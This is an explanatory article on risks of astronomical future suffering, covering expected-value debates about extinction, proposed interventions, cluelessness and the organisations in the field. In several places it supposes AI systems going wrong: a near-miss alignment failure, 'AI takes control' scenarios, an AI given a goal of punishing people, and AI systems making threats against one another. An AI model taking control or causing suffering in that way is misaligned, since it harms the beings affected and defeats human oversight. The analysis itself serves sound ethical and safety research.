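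The Center for Reducing Suffering compares one objection with "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for $100 and promises infinite money in return. Any chance that he is honest seems to make paying worthwhile, which most people find absurd. One solution is to ignore extremely small probabilities, but it is unclear whether to set the cutoff at one in a million, a billion or a trillion.

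The Center replies that s-risks are too likely to ignore under such a rule. That is right if their combined chance is 1% or even 0.1%. But if every estimate is far too high, the combined chance could be tiny even with many routes. For example, ten routes with a one-in-a-billion chance each add up to only one in 100 million.

One person's chance of preventing an s-risk can also be tiny even when the probability of the s-risk is not. Suppose an s-risk has a 1% probability, and one person's career lowers that probability by a millionth of its value. The career then has a one in 100 million chance of preventing the disaster. Someone who ignores probabilities below one in a million would see no reason to pursue it. Yet if 10,000 people each achieve the same reduction, their combined chance of preventing the disaster is one in 10,000. People following this rule would act if they decided as a group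 but not if each decided alone, which seems like a flaw in the rule. Better forecasts could show how often the rule would affect decisions, but not whether people should follow it.

S-risks also differ from the stranger's promise, which can be of any size, because physics limits how large they can be. Estimates of the number of future minds depend on measurable quantities such as the number of stars and the energy they release. The Center for Reducing Suffering also points out that cruelty, indifference and natural processes have already caused mass suffering. The comparison with the stranger is much fairer for the most speculative possibilities. Althaus and Gloor mention that an AI might create new universes if physics allows it, which they consider unlikely. Nobody has a good way to estimate the probability of that, and the amount of suffering it could cause has no obvious limit.

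## Preventing extinction and preventing suffering

Humanity can cause an s-risk only if it survives, so forecasts of how much happiness and suffering the future will contain affect whether its survival is worth working for.

In their essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor compare reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets. A few tickets bring utopia, others bring happiness mixed with serious suffering, and the worst bring suffering on an unprecedented scale. Buying more tickets is good, they argue, only if expected happiness (H) divided by expected suffering (S) is greater than the buyer's exchange rate (k):

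H/S > k.

People who agree about what the future would contain can still disagree about whether humanity should survive, because they weigh suffering differently against happiness. Suppose survival would lead to 100 units of happiness and 5 of suffering in expectation, while extinction would lead to neither. Survival is then good on balance for anyone whose exchange rate, the number of units of happiness needed to outweigh one unit of suffering, is below 20. At a rate of 10, survival is worth 100 − 10 × 5 = 50, so raising its chance by one percentage point adds 0.5 units of value. At a rate of 50, survival is worth 100 − 50 × 5 = −150, so the same increase removes 1.5 units.

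Meeting the condition isn't enough to make preventing extinction the top priority. The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, points out that this priority depends on the future having a highly positive expected value. At an exchange rate of 19, survival in the example is worth only 5 units, while removing one unit of suffering from the surviving future would be worth 19.

### What the condition leaves out

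The universe may not stay empty without people. Let H₀ and S₀ be the happiness and suffering that would occur after human extinction. Survival is then better if

H − H₀ > k(S − S₀).

Suppose the future would contain 100 units of happiness and 5 of suffering if humanity survives, but 10 units of happiness and 4 of suffering, all experienced by other beings, if it doesn't. Survival then adds 90 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, so even someone who thinks it takes 50 units of happiness to outweigh one of suffering should favour it.

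Wild animals would probably survive human extinction. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz note that humanity's main effect on wild animals so far has been to reduce their numbers by destroying their habitat. If most wild animals have bad lives, human extinction would let that suffering grow again, and nobody would be left to relieve it, for example by vaccinating them. But people might also take wildlife to other planets. A one in a million chance that they fill ten million planets with it adds ten Earths' worth of wild animals in expectation, which could easily outweigh anything people do for the animals on Earth.

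The condition also uses the average future, although a particular measure may save humanity only in unusual futures. If humanity survives a nuclear war only because a bunker kept ten thousand people alive, the future those survivors build could be better or worse than average.

Extinction also matters for reasons other than future happiness and suffering. It would kill billions of people who want to live. Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction?* discusses recent theories on which humanity's existence also has value in itself. Someone who accepts such a theory could want humanity to survive even if the ratio of future happiness to suffering fell somewhat below her exchange rate.

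### Is survival good in expectation?

In 2018, Brauner and Grosse-Holz made the most detailed case for survival. They assume that welfare adds up across beings and that creating a happy being is good. Simply adding up welfare leads to the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which many people reject. Under this conclusion, a world where any number of people live in agony is better than a paradise if it also contains enough people whose lives are barely worth living. A finite exchange rate between suffering and happiness doesn't avoid this, since a rate of 50 only means that it takes 50 times as many barely good lives to outweigh the agony. A lexical view avoids it, but defenders of that view have to answer the sequence argument.

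Brauner and Grosse-Holz first imagine that humanity settles space much as it is now, taking farmed and wild animals along. In their model, this future is good if an animal's welfare counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but bad if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. With the square root, an animal with a millionth as many neurons as a person counts for a thousandth as much as a person instead of a millionth, so the suffering of small wild animals dominates the total. Since nobody knows the right weighting, extrapolating from the present does little to settle whether this future would be good.

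Brauner and Grosse-Holz mainly argue that future people, or whatever replaces them, are unlikely to want exactly what we consider terrible. They think such agents are much more likely to share the values we would have after careful reflection, or to care about things that leave us indifferent, as a paperclip maximiser does. They therefore expect these agents to devote far more resources to making minds as happy as possible than to making minds suffer. They think this happiness could outweigh any suffering among digital workers, because designers would optimise workers for their jobs rather than for intense feeling.

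This is a good reason to doubt that sadists will shape most of the future, but agents can cause suffering without wanting it. Someone who fills planets with wildlife because she loves nature does not want the animals to starve. Civilisations that spread widely will also tend to value expansion, so their moral reflection may start with a bias towards creating more life. And if human values are complex, a good future may take more resources to create than simple pain does. The argument is fairly convincing for someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally. But for someone who gives suffering 50 times as much weight as happiness, a future with 20 times as much happiness as suffering would still be bad.

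Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that aliens, or animals that evolve intelligence on Earth after us, might settle space if we don't. They expect such civilisations to share fewer of our values, which gives pessimists in particular a reason to prefer human survival. Suppose a pessimist, after applying her exchange rate, expects human settlement to bring 40 units of good and 60 of bad, a total of −20. She expects another civilisation to bring 25 of good and 75 of bad, or −50. If that civilisation has a 50% chance of replacing ours, extinction is worth −25 and survival is slightly better. If the chance is 30%, extinction is worth −15 and survival is worse. A civilisation that starts millions of years later will probably also settle less space, which makes the effective chance of replacement lower than it first appears.

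Future people might also relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. In what they call wild guesses, Brauner and Grosse-Holz give a 20% chance that the universe already contains beings we would care about. They assume that if it does, a quarter of altruistic resources would go to relieving those beings' suffering. They also assume that future agents will devote 40 times as many resources to helping as to deliberate harm. Under these assumptions, humanity would relieve about twice as much suffering as it created.

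The result depends heavily on the ratio of 40 to 1. At 21 to 1, humanity would relieve as much suffering as it created, and at 10 to 1 it would create more than twice as much as it relieved. The calculation also leaves out unintended new suffering, which may be the largest part.

Their last argument is that work to prevent extinction has other benefits. Efforts to prevent nuclear war, for example, also make smaller catastrophes less likely and encourage countries to cooperate. They roughly estimate that the long-term benefit of preventing smaller catastrophes is about half that of preventing extinction. These benefits strengthen the case for the work, but someone who mainly wants cooperation could probably achieve more by promoting it directly.

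Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that targeted work against extinction may look neutral or unexciting to someone with an unusual and very suffering-focused view. They quote three writers with such views, who disagree with one another. Gloor tentatively thinks the added stability doesn't make up for the greater chance of an enormous future, though he makes an exception for AI alignment. Pearce stresses that only humans or their successors could end the suffering of other animals. Tomasik stopped supporting work on extinction risks other than AI, partly because engineered diseases might kill everyone instead of just causing chaos. All three positions are compatible with the condition because they rest on different forecasts of what survivors would do.

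### Surviving first and deciding later

Survival could also be worth securing for its option value, the benefit of leaving a decision to people who will know more. MacAskill relies on this when he argues that survival lets humanity correct its moral mistakes, though DiGiovanni doubts that this opportunity would last.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz find a more general problem. To keep space unsettled, later generations would have to understand what settling it would lead to, care enough to give up the profits, and stop every group that wanted to go anyway. Generations that could do all this would probably have settled space fairly humanely. The table shows the values the pair invented for space settlement, depending on who controls the future and which moral view is right.

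| Moral view that turns out to be right | Indifferent agents in control | Good agents, who can't stop | Good agents, who can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing suffering matters most | −100 | −10 | 0 |
| Creating happiness matters too | −5 | 100 | 100 |

If both views and both kinds of agent are equally likely, the expected value is −3.75 when good agents can't stop and −1.25 when they can. The option to stop adds 2.5 units by removing the loss of 10. The loss of 100 remains because indifferent agents would never stop.

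The option value of avoiding extinction is larger for someone who trusts future people but is unsure which moral view is right, and close to zero for someone who mainly fears that nobody with good values will be in charge. Since most s-risk scenarios involve indifference, malice or conflict, option value gives people worried about s-risks only a modest reason to put survival first.

### The world-exploder and the replacement

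Views on which survival is bad may seem to recommend ending the world. Smart (1958), in *Negative utilitarianism*, called someone who would do this a "benevolent world-exploder". He argued that most people would consider the act wicked, and that adding principles such as tolerance and opposition to tyranny doesn't fully solve the problem. Tabatabaei (2026), in *From The Decrease of Suffering to The Destruction of The World*, calls this objection one of the most important challenges to negative utilitarianism.

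Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, observes that critics who use this argument often favour traditional utilitarianism, and replies that their theory has a similar problem. Suppose eight billion people have lives worth 50 units each, and someone could painlessly kill them all and create eight billion others with lives worth 51. The total would rise by eight billion units, so a traditional utilitarian should approve.

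This reply seems to remove one reason for preferring traditional utilitarianism, but it doesn't make destroying the world any more acceptable. Views that combine a priority on suffering with a ban on killing avoid both problems. *Exit Duty Generator* (Häyry, 2023) instead revises negative utilitarianism, basing it on frustrated needs so that it doesn't imply a duty to end all sentient life.

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks considers the replacement problem a practical concern as well as a thought experiment. *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. If one star could support 10^25 happy digital minds, they would outnumber living people by about a million billion to one. A classical utilitarian might therefore accept a high risk of extinction for a slightly better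 chance of creating them.

Hendrycks's criticism applies to people who want to create happiness, while Smart's applies to people who want only to prevent suffering. A strict negative utilitarian would have no reason to gamble human lives on creating blissful AIs. Knutsson's objection to imposing extreme risks on some for the pure benefit of others also counts against the gamble. How many people at AI companies would take it is a factual question that can't be settled by arithmetic or philosophy.

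### Why the two camps should cooperate

A person who expects the future to be bad has strong practical reasons not to try to bring about extinction. An attempt would be far more likely to cause war or collapse than to kill everyone, and the survivors might be more violent and less willing to cooperate. The attempt would also turn people against the idea of reducing suffering. And anyone's moral views or forecasts could be wrong, which makes it particularly unwise to act on them in a way that can't be reversed.

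Even peaceful opposition would be wasteful. Suppose one group spends $1 million on raising humanity's chance of survival and another spends $1 million on blocking that work. If they are equally effective, the $2 million achieves nothing. If the second group instead works on reducing s-risks in futures where humanity survives, it gets something it wants, and the first group gets a better future.

Althaus and Gloor recommend a division of labour in which people concerned about s-risks complement efforts to secure humanity's survival by working on what could go wrong. They expect cooperation to give everyone who cares about the long-term future a better chance of prevailing over those who don't. They fear a decline if everyone just follows their own incentives, and think cooperation would make it easier to stop. In return, people working on survival would have to avoid measures that make terrible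 futures much more likely, even when those measures slightly reduce the risk of extinction.

### Which measures serve both aims

The conflict is smaller in practice than in theory, because many measures affect both the chance of survival and what survivors do.

| Measure | Effect on extinction risk | Effect on s-risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing wars between great powers | Lower | Lower, since there would be fewer arms races and threats | Helps both |
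| Improving political institutions | Probably lower | Lower if they restrain cruel leaders and protect weaker groups | Helps both |
| Disaster shelters | Lower | Possibly higher, if survivors rebuild with worse values | May trade one off against the other |
| Self-sufficient space settlements | Lower for some disasters | Higher, if they begin large-scale expansion before anyone can govern it | May trade one off against the other |
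| Preventing engineered pandemics | Lower | Could go either way | Unclear |
| AI alignment | Lower if it works | Depends on the goals and mistakes involved | Unclear |

Knutsson suggests, for example, that both aims could be served by helping victims of wars of aggression in ways that also strengthen their defences, which would relieve suffering now and make future attacks less rewarding. But outside help can also prolong or widen a war.

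The case against shelters is weaker than the table might suggest. Althaus and Gloor fear that rebuilding would lead to worse values and more dangerous arms races. But Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks a civilisation that successfully rebuilt would recover most of its potential to do good. No one has seen a global civilisation rebuild, so the disagreement is mostly about how much decent values depend on luck.

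It is unclear whether preventing pandemics would reduce future suffering, but it is worthwhile on almost any view, because a pandemic could kill billions of people without ending humanity. Disease surveillance may also make rival countries less afraid of biological attacks from each other. Someone focused on s-risks could therefore support pandemic prevention without making it their own priority.

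A third possibility is to improve the future without changing the chance of survival. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, and its future would then be worth 20 on a scale from 0 for extinction to 100 for the best possible future. The expected value is 18. Eliminating extinction risk would raise it to 20, while doubling the value of the future if humanity survives would raise it to 36. Reducing s-risks is one way to improve that future, and *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) makes a broader case for improving it.

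Brauner and Grosse-Holz respond that preventing a specific disaster this century is easier than steering events for millions of years afterwards. They may be right about vague projects, such as spreading better values and hoping they last. Their argument is weaker against work on a decision that people will soon make and can't easily reverse, such as which goals to give a powerful AI.

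## Proposed interventions and whether they could work

To prevent an s-risk in a future where humanity survives, people would have to change something now that still matters when the danger arises. DiGiovanni takes two tests for this from MacAskill. The change must be contingent, meaning that it wouldn't have happened anyway, and persistent, meaning that later events won't undo it.

Many good reforms would fail one of these tests. A campaign that wins a law five years early gains only five years if the law was coming anyway. Even a law that would not have passed without the campaign may not last. If the law has a 5% chance of being repealed each year, it has about a 0.6% chance of surviving a century. But if lock-in happens in 20 years, the law has about a 36% chance of still being in force, and it might then last indefinitely. This is why many proposals focus on events that could cause lock-in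 soon.

The philosopher Nick Beckstead distinguishes targeted interventions, which aim at fairly specific effects, from broad ones, which rely on ripple effects that nobody can foresee in detail. An EA Forum article explains that, in one sense of the distinction, broad interventions work through many causal paths with many steps each, while targeted ones work through few paths with few steps. For example, correcting a flaw in how developers train AI is targeted, and promoting peace is broad. DiGiovanni thinks targeted work is generally less likely to backfire because it changes fewer things. But it depends more on a particular forecast, and may achieve nothing if that forecast is wrong.

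### Making AI safer

Sotala and Gloor describe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a possible cause of s-risks and a possible cure. It could be a cure if it became a singleton, a single decision-maker with no rivals, because it could then end harmful competition. For example, nearly everyone would gain if all countries halved their armies and spent the savings on infrastructure, but no country wants to disarm alone. Competition could similarly force firms to use digital workers that suffer.

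Whether it would do so depends on its goals. An AI that cared only about humans might ignore the suffering of digital workers. A classical utilitarian AI might accept their suffering to settle space sooner, since by one estimate each second of delay loses 10^14 potential lives. Sotala and Gloor also consider an AI that gives every living person a planet or galaxy to rule without restrictions. If one person in a million used theirs for torture, there would be about 8,000 such places.

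An AI that learned its goals from human history could also adopt values that people have since abandoned. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they thought it might cause improper dreams, which they considered worse than the pain.

Sotala and Gloor still recommend general work on AI alignment, because most people don't want vast suffering and an AI that shared their values would try to prevent it. DiGiovanni doubts that alignment work reliably reduces s-risks. It could help a malevolent person control a powerful AI, or produce an AI that spreads sentient life without protecting it. It could also turn a complete failure of alignment into a near miss.

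A small chance of a near miss can outweigh a high success rate. Suppose that, in the futures where alignment research makes a difference, it replaces a complete failure with success 99% of the time and with a near miss 1% of the time. If a complete failure causes 1 unit of suffering and a success causes 0.2, the research reduces expected suffering only if a near miss causes less than about 80 units. Nobody knows whether a near miss would cause ten times as much suffering as a complete failure or a thousand times as much.

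Sotala and Gloor suggest giving AI a simpler fallback goal that takes over if the main one fails safety checks. Avoiding terrible outcomes seems easier than getting every detail of human values right, so a fallback could work even when full alignment doesn't. But people would have to agree on the checks, and the fallback would have to activate at the right time. A fallback goal of reducing suffering would also leave the AI open to threats.

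DiGiovanni thinks research on cooperation between AI systems, including surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements, is more robust than alignment work. He also favours coordination between AI companies. Rival companies that train their systems separately might give them incompatible standards for bargaining, and companies in a race have little reason to pay for safeguards that matter only in rare disasters.

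### Widening moral concern

In *How can we reduce s-risks?*, Baumann (2021) argues that the values of future decision-makers may matter more than anything else. Powerful people who cared about animals and digital minds would be less likely to exploit them and more likely to relieve natural suffering. The end of the slave trade is an encouraging precedent, though the growth of animal farming is discouraging.

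Greater concern could also increase suffering. DiGiovanni cites Tomasik and Vinding for the argument that people who see other beings' lives as valuable may create more such beings, some of whom will have miserable lives. The table shows how this could happen in a civilisation that would otherwise run a trillion digital minds as workers.

| Attitude towards digital minds | Minds created | Share who are miserable | Miserable minds |
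|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | 1 trillion | 5% | 50 billion |
| Concern for the welfare of existing minds | 1 trillion | 1% | 10 billion |
| The same concern, and a belief that creating more minds is good | 10 trillion | 1% | 100 billion |
| The same belief, with much stricter protection | 10 trillion | 0.1% | 10 billion |

In the third row, each mind is one-fifth as likely to be miserable as under indifference, but there are ten times as many minds, so the number of miserable minds doubles. In general, wider concern increases that number if it multiplies the population by a larger factor than it divides the share who are miserable.

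A classical utilitarian might still prefer the third row because it also contains 9.9 trillion minds that aren't miserable. But for reducing s-risks, it matters which kind of concern spreads. Teaching people that digital minds can suffer gives them a reason to protect those minds, but if people come to see digital lives as precious, they also have a reason to create more. Baumann suggests promoting suffering-focused ethics alongside wider concern, partly to counter this effect.

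There is no evidence on how strongly concern for digital minds would affect their numbers. The demand for labour might determine how many digital workers exist, whatever people think of them, and concern would then mostly help. But if settlers are deciding whether to fill empty galaxies, their beliefs about the value of new lives could greatly affect how many they create.

Wider concern could also make a near miss worse, because an AI that misunderstood happiness would harm more beings if its developers had taught it to care about more kinds of mind. Baumann also worries about a political backlash and advises advocates to avoid needlessly controversial tactics. He thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if the best campaigns for animals today were also the best way to prevent s-risks.

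Promoting suffering-focused ethics could provoke other groups to promote opposing values. DiGiovanni also fears that some converts would take drastic action based on a crude calculation of what reduces suffering. He recommends arguments that open-minded people would welcome even if they end up disagreeing. These could include arguments against retributivism.

### Leaders, politics and law

If malevolent people are more likely to gain power and more likely to misuse it, keeping them out of power should reduce both s-risks and ordinary atrocities. One proposal is to screen candidates for important positions, but malevolence is rare enough that even a good test would flag mostly people who aren't malevolent. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 candidates are malevolent, and a test identifies 90% of them but also flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag 9 malevolent people and about 50 others. A ruling party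 could also use such a test as an excuse to exclude its opponents.

DiGiovanni suggests that AI companies strengthen their internal checks and balances and protect their systems from hackers, so that no single person can take control of a powerful AI. This seems more practical than screening because it doesn't require anyone to diagnose a leader, and it would also limit leaders who are reckless or fanatical but not malevolent.

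Baumann also discusses using genetic technology to select against malevolent traits. Children selected this way would need decades to reach power, which may be too late if lock-in is near, and a government that controlled the selection could favour obedience instead. Knutsson points out that anyone trying to improve people's moral character must first decide which traits to encourage, and suggests compassion.

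Less polarised politics could also help. If 10% of voters cared about digital minds, a party that could take full power with 51% of the vote could ignore them. Under a system that rewarded compromise, those voters might win protections that ask little of others, in return for supporting something else. DiGiovanni also expects international cooperation to slow technological races. But a compromise could also include concessions to people who want harsh punishments, and a more stable political system would preserve bad laws as well as good ones.

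Baumann's suggestions for reducing polarisation include voting reform, public service broadcasting, compulsory voting and citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people discuss an issue in depth. Each might be worthwhile for other reasons, but he offers little evidence that they would reduce s-risks. The causal path is long, and later governments could reverse the reforms before they affected any decision about digital minds or space.

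He also recommends research on how to make existing laws against threats and extortion apply to future conflicts, for example through a United Nations convention against using AI to make threats. This is one of the more concrete political proposals, but the worst conflicts would probably involve agents powerful enough to ignore the law.

### Governing space settlement

There is no coherent plan for governing space in the long term, which is why Baumann calls it "a free-for-all". That is somewhat too strong, since the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory there. But the treaty has no rules on how settlers should treat digital minds or animals. Countries might find it easier to agree on such rules now, before they know who would benefit from breaking them.

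Enforcing the rules would be much harder. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away, so an inspector on Earth would wait over eight years for a reply. The rules would probably have to be built into the settlers' institutions or machines before they left. This would make the rules last, but it would also make any mistakes in them hard to correct.

Rather than rely on a benevolent singleton, Baumann would ideally distribute future technology so that no single actor could cause an s-risk, though he can't see a concrete way to do this. Suppose each possible ruler has an independent 0.1% chance of being cruel. If one ruler controls a thousand galaxies, there is a 0.1% chance that all of them are cruelly governed. If a thousand rulers control one galaxy each, there is a 63% chance that at least one galaxy is cruelly governed. The expected number of cruelly governed galaxies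 is one in both cases. Dividing power therefore makes a total catastrophe less likely but doesn't reduce expected suffering unless the rulers can restrain one another. It could also increase suffering by creating more opportunities for war and threats.

### Protecting digital minds before anyone knows whether they suffer

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. The ban could prevent suffering by stopping people from creating minds capable of it, and the delay would give researchers time to learn what suffering requires. If Caviola and Saad's respondents are roughly right about when digital minds will arrive, the ban would cover an important period.

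Metzinger's proposed ban would be difficult to apply because no accepted test can identify a conscious machine. A company could say that it was only building a better assistant, and might believe it. The ban's effect would then depend largely on what counts as knowingly taking a risk. A strict interpretation could stop much of AI development, while a loose one would not cover minds that companies create by accident. Careful researchers might also obey the ban while careless ones ignored it, which would leave the research to people who care less about suffering.

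Baumann warns against trying to stop technological progress in general, because this would antagonise everyone who wants its benefits. He allows, however, that slower progress could be part of a political compromise. Metzinger's proposal is narrower and might face less opposition, at least while companies can earn as much from machines that feel nothing. The proposal should probably exempt research on how to recognise and avoid suffering, which Sotala and Gloor consider especially useful.

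AI companies can also take precautions without waiting for a law. In August 2025, Anthropic let two of its Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users, partly in case the models have welfare that matters. In November it promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Stored weights would let later researchers study the models and perhaps make amends to them if they turn out to have been harmed.

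These measures cost little, so they are reasonable even if current models probably feel nothing. But a model that can leave an abusive conversation may still be unable to leave unpleasant work, and a company can easily withdraw a voluntary policy when it becomes expensive. The measures would matter most for s-risks if they led to standards that other companies had to follow. They might instead reassure the public that the problem had been dealt with.

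### Building capacity for later

People in the future will know more about which dangers are real, but may have less time to prepare. Baumann therefore makes a strong case for building capacity now, by developing knowledge, contacts and a community that will still care about suffering later. DiGiovanni adds that people could write detailed guides to the risk factors and study useful fields such as history, economics and game theory.

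Suppose effort made 20 years from now would prevent three times as much suffering as the same effort today, because people would know how to direct it. Waiting is then better if there is more than a one in three chance that the community keeps its aims and lock-in hasn't happened by then. A community can easily lose its aims over 20 years, especially if it grows by recruiting people with other priorities. People who want to cause suffering or make threats could also get ideas from its research.

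### The cluelessness objection

All these proposals assume that people can tell whether an action will make the distant future better or worse. The philosopher Hilary Greaves examined this assumption in her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*. Some unforeseeable effects are fairly easy to set aside because they seem to cancel out. For example, helping somebody across a road might eventually lead to the birth of a tyrant, but not helping might do the same, and there is no reason to think either is more likely.

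Greaves is more troubled by what she calls complex cluelessness, in which there are good reasons to expect one action to have better effects overall, good reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Widening moral concern is an example, since it could protect digital minds or increase their number.

DiGiovanni (2025) takes the problem further in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*. By "unawareness" he means that people have never thought of some possible outcomes and can describe others only vaguely. "AI takes control", for example, covers a huge range of futures, some far worse than others. This differs from uncertainty about the roll of a die, where all six possible results are known.

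In the earlier alignment example, the research prevents about 0.7 units of suffering in expectation if a near miss causes 10 units, but adds about 9.2 if a near miss causes 1,000. Choosing a number in between would give a precise answer, but DiGiovanni would call the choice arbitrary if no evidence supports it. He would say the research is neither better than doing nothing, nor worse, nor equally good. An additional benefit of 0.1 units wouldn't change this, because whether the research reduces expected suffering would still depend on the number chosen.

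DiGiovanni (2026) argues in *Cluelessness* that to prefer one action for impartial reasons, a person must have grounds to expect that its total consequences are better. Everyone's understanding of the consequences across the whole cosmos, he says, is too vague to provide such grounds. If he is right, concern for total welfare gives nobody a reason to choose any action over another.

One objection is that unforeseen effects should cancel out, like those of helping someone across a road. DiGiovanni replies that discovering a new consideration usually changes what people should expect from the remaining ones, so there is no reason to think they balance exactly. Another objection is that people have to choose something. He agrees, but says having to choose doesn't create an impartial reason for either option.

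Richard Ngo's objection may be harder to answer. He argues that people also have vague and incomplete knowledge when they make ordinary decisions, yet they don't seem clueless about those. DiGiovanni answers that people understand ordinary problems much better, and that a comparison fails only when it depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. This explains the difference in principle, but people will disagree about which choices are arbitrary. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* recommends starting instead with the reasons for and against particular actions. Most people probably decide this way already, but it helps less in choosing between projects whose main effects lie far in the future.

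### Replies from lock-in and robustness

In his earlier guide to s-risks, DiGiovanni answered cluelessness by pointing to lock-in, which shortens the period people need to forecast. He later found this reply inadequate, partly because people's efforts may not lead towards the locked-in future they intend. For example, someone trying to stop AI from taking control might accidentally speed up a dangerous race. The reply is most convincing for narrow choices, such as whether to give an AI a goal of punishing people forever.

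Another reply is to choose actions that seem good in many futures. Examples are Knutsson's preference for measures that don't increase the risk of severe suffering and DiGiovanni's earlier suggestion of promoting norms against taking such risks. This approach protects against mistakes in any one forecast, but not against a consideration that would reverse all the forecasts. Moral circle expansion shows that a proposal can seem safe until people examine it and find a serious drawback.

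Cluelessness gives no reason to think that interventions are harmful, and it applies just as much to preventing extinction or doing nothing. DiGiovanni also stresses that other moral reasons remain, such as honesty and compassion. A developer would not need to calculate the effects on distant galaxies before refusing to build a mind that begs for its pain to stop. The objection is much more damaging to claims that one long-term project is several times as effective as another.

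The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* include research on "strategic readiness", the study of when and how interventions reliably reduce s-risks. The work would involve scenario planning, modelling the effects of interventions, and "nearcasting", which means working out what people should do if major AI developments arrive soon, in a world much like today's.

Suppose an AI policy would prevent 10 units of suffering if only a few companies lead the field, but add 10 units if many do. If both situations are equally likely, adopting the policy now has an expected benefit of zero. Preparing it and waiting to see which situation arises has an expected benefit of 5, since people would use it only where it helps. Even if the delay halved the policy's effect, the expected benefit of waiting would be 2.5. But waiting helps only if researchers have identified the right condition and can recognise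 it before it is too late to act. If the policy's effect depends on something nobody has thought of, people could wait until only a few companies lead the field and still do harm by adopting it.

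## Who works on suffering risks, and the hazards of discussing them

At most a few dozen people work mainly on suffering risks, and many of them have worked together. The idea goes back to Tomasik's essay *Risks of astronomical future suffering*. Althaus and Gloor, who credit him with essentially coining the term, date the essay to 2013. Later bibliographies give 2019 or 2023, probably because he kept revising it.

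In July 2013, volunteers founded the Foundational Research Institute, now the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). CLR's *Transparency* page lists no expenses for that year and $28,422 for 2014. CLR was a project of the Swiss charity Effective Altruism Foundation and its predecessors until the end of 2021, when it became an independent charity based in London.

Althaus and Gloor argued in a 2016 essay that s-risks were neglected, and tried to explain why. People may work to prevent extinction out of concern for their own and their families' survival, as well as out of altruism. S-risks don't provide this personal motive because they mostly lie in the distant future, and their victims may have small or unusual minds that arouse little empathy. When Althaus and Gloor last edited the essay, in 2019, they described CLR as the only organisation focused mainly on s-risks.

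Daniel's 2017 talk at an effective altruism conference in Boston brought the idea to more people in that movement, whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can. In 2022 Baumann published *Avoiding the Worst*, a book on how to prevent s-risks. He co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), the other main organisation in the field.

### Reception in effective altruism

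80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, published a short profile called *'S-risks'* in September 2022 (Hilton, 2022). The organization estimated that fewer than 50 people in the world worked explicitly on reducing s-risks. It suggested that this work could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but rated it only "sometimes recommended" because the organization knew of fewer good opportunities than in its top priority areas.

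Hilton's other reason for putting extinction first was that he guessed worse outcomes were much less likely, partly because agents generally try to be happy and avoid suffering. He still considered it plausible that the future would contain far more suffering than Earth has seen so far, especially if the population became enormous. He added that these probabilities were hard to know because so little research existed. A low priority can therefore reinforce itself, because fewer people then do the research that might show whether it should be higher.

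The subject has gained little attention since. In 2026, 80,000 Hours lists s-risks among its "emerging priorities", alongside space governance and the moral status of digital minds. Its archive has 11 items tagged "S-risks", compared with 46 on engineered pandemics. Nine of the 11 are podcast episodes, and most of their titles are about other subjects, such as how to feed everyone through a nuclear winter.

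Some people find the subject alarming as well as marginal. If preventing suffering matters most, ending humanity might seem to be a solution, as Smart objected long ago to negative utilitarianism. People who hope for a flourishing future in space may also see s-risk researchers as opponents. CLR has tried to answer both worries. Its *About us* page says that large amounts of happiness can't easily outweigh extreme suffering, but CLR also commits itself there to cooperation and to a commonsense view that several things have value.

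In 2019 the Effective Altruism Foundation drew up guidelines for people writing about pessimistic views of the future. It advised them to stress cooperation and moral uncertainty, and to think about how readers might misunderstand them. This advice seems sensible for a small group with unpopular views. But a reader who knows about the guidelines can't be sure whether a cautious conclusion reflects what the writer believes or how the writer wants to come across.

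### The Center on Long-Term Risk

CLR's leadership changed twice in 2025. Jesse Clifton, whose work on conflict between AI systems is discussed above, stepped down as executive director in January. Tristan Cook became managing director and Mia Taylor became research director. Taylor left in August for Forethought, another research organisation, and Niels Warncke now leads the empirical research. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2025* (2025), Taylor thought she would have more positive impact working on other longtermist priorities. This is one person's judgement, but she knew the research unusually well.

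The Center on Long-Term Risk now has two research agendas, one on harmful personas in language models and the other on safe Pareto improvements. In the first half of 2026, the personas team produced five publications, some with outside researchers, and mentored 15 people on three further projects. The conceptual team held a workshop, published its agenda and began building a test of how well AI models understand safe Pareto improvements. But the center's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes its capacity for work on safe Pareto improvements as "very limited" and says this is holding back progress.

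The summer fellowship, CLR's main way of training new researchers, is similarly imbalanced. Six of the eight fellows in 2026 are working on personas, one on safe Pareto improvements and one on broader questions about s-risks. Work on personas is probably easier to staff, because it uses ordinary machine-learning skills and overlaps with what AI companies already study. That overlap also makes it less neglected than work that only a few people know how to do.

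CLR's accounts are public because it is a registered charity. The table's figures for 2022 to 2024 come from the Charity Commission's *Center on Long-Term Risk* page, and those for 2025 come from CLR's *2025 Budget*.

| Year | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | £3.38 million | £1.72 million |
| 2023 | £3.04 million | £2.01 million |
| 2024 | £2.31 million | £2.36 million |
| 2025 (budget) | £1.97 million | £1.50 million |

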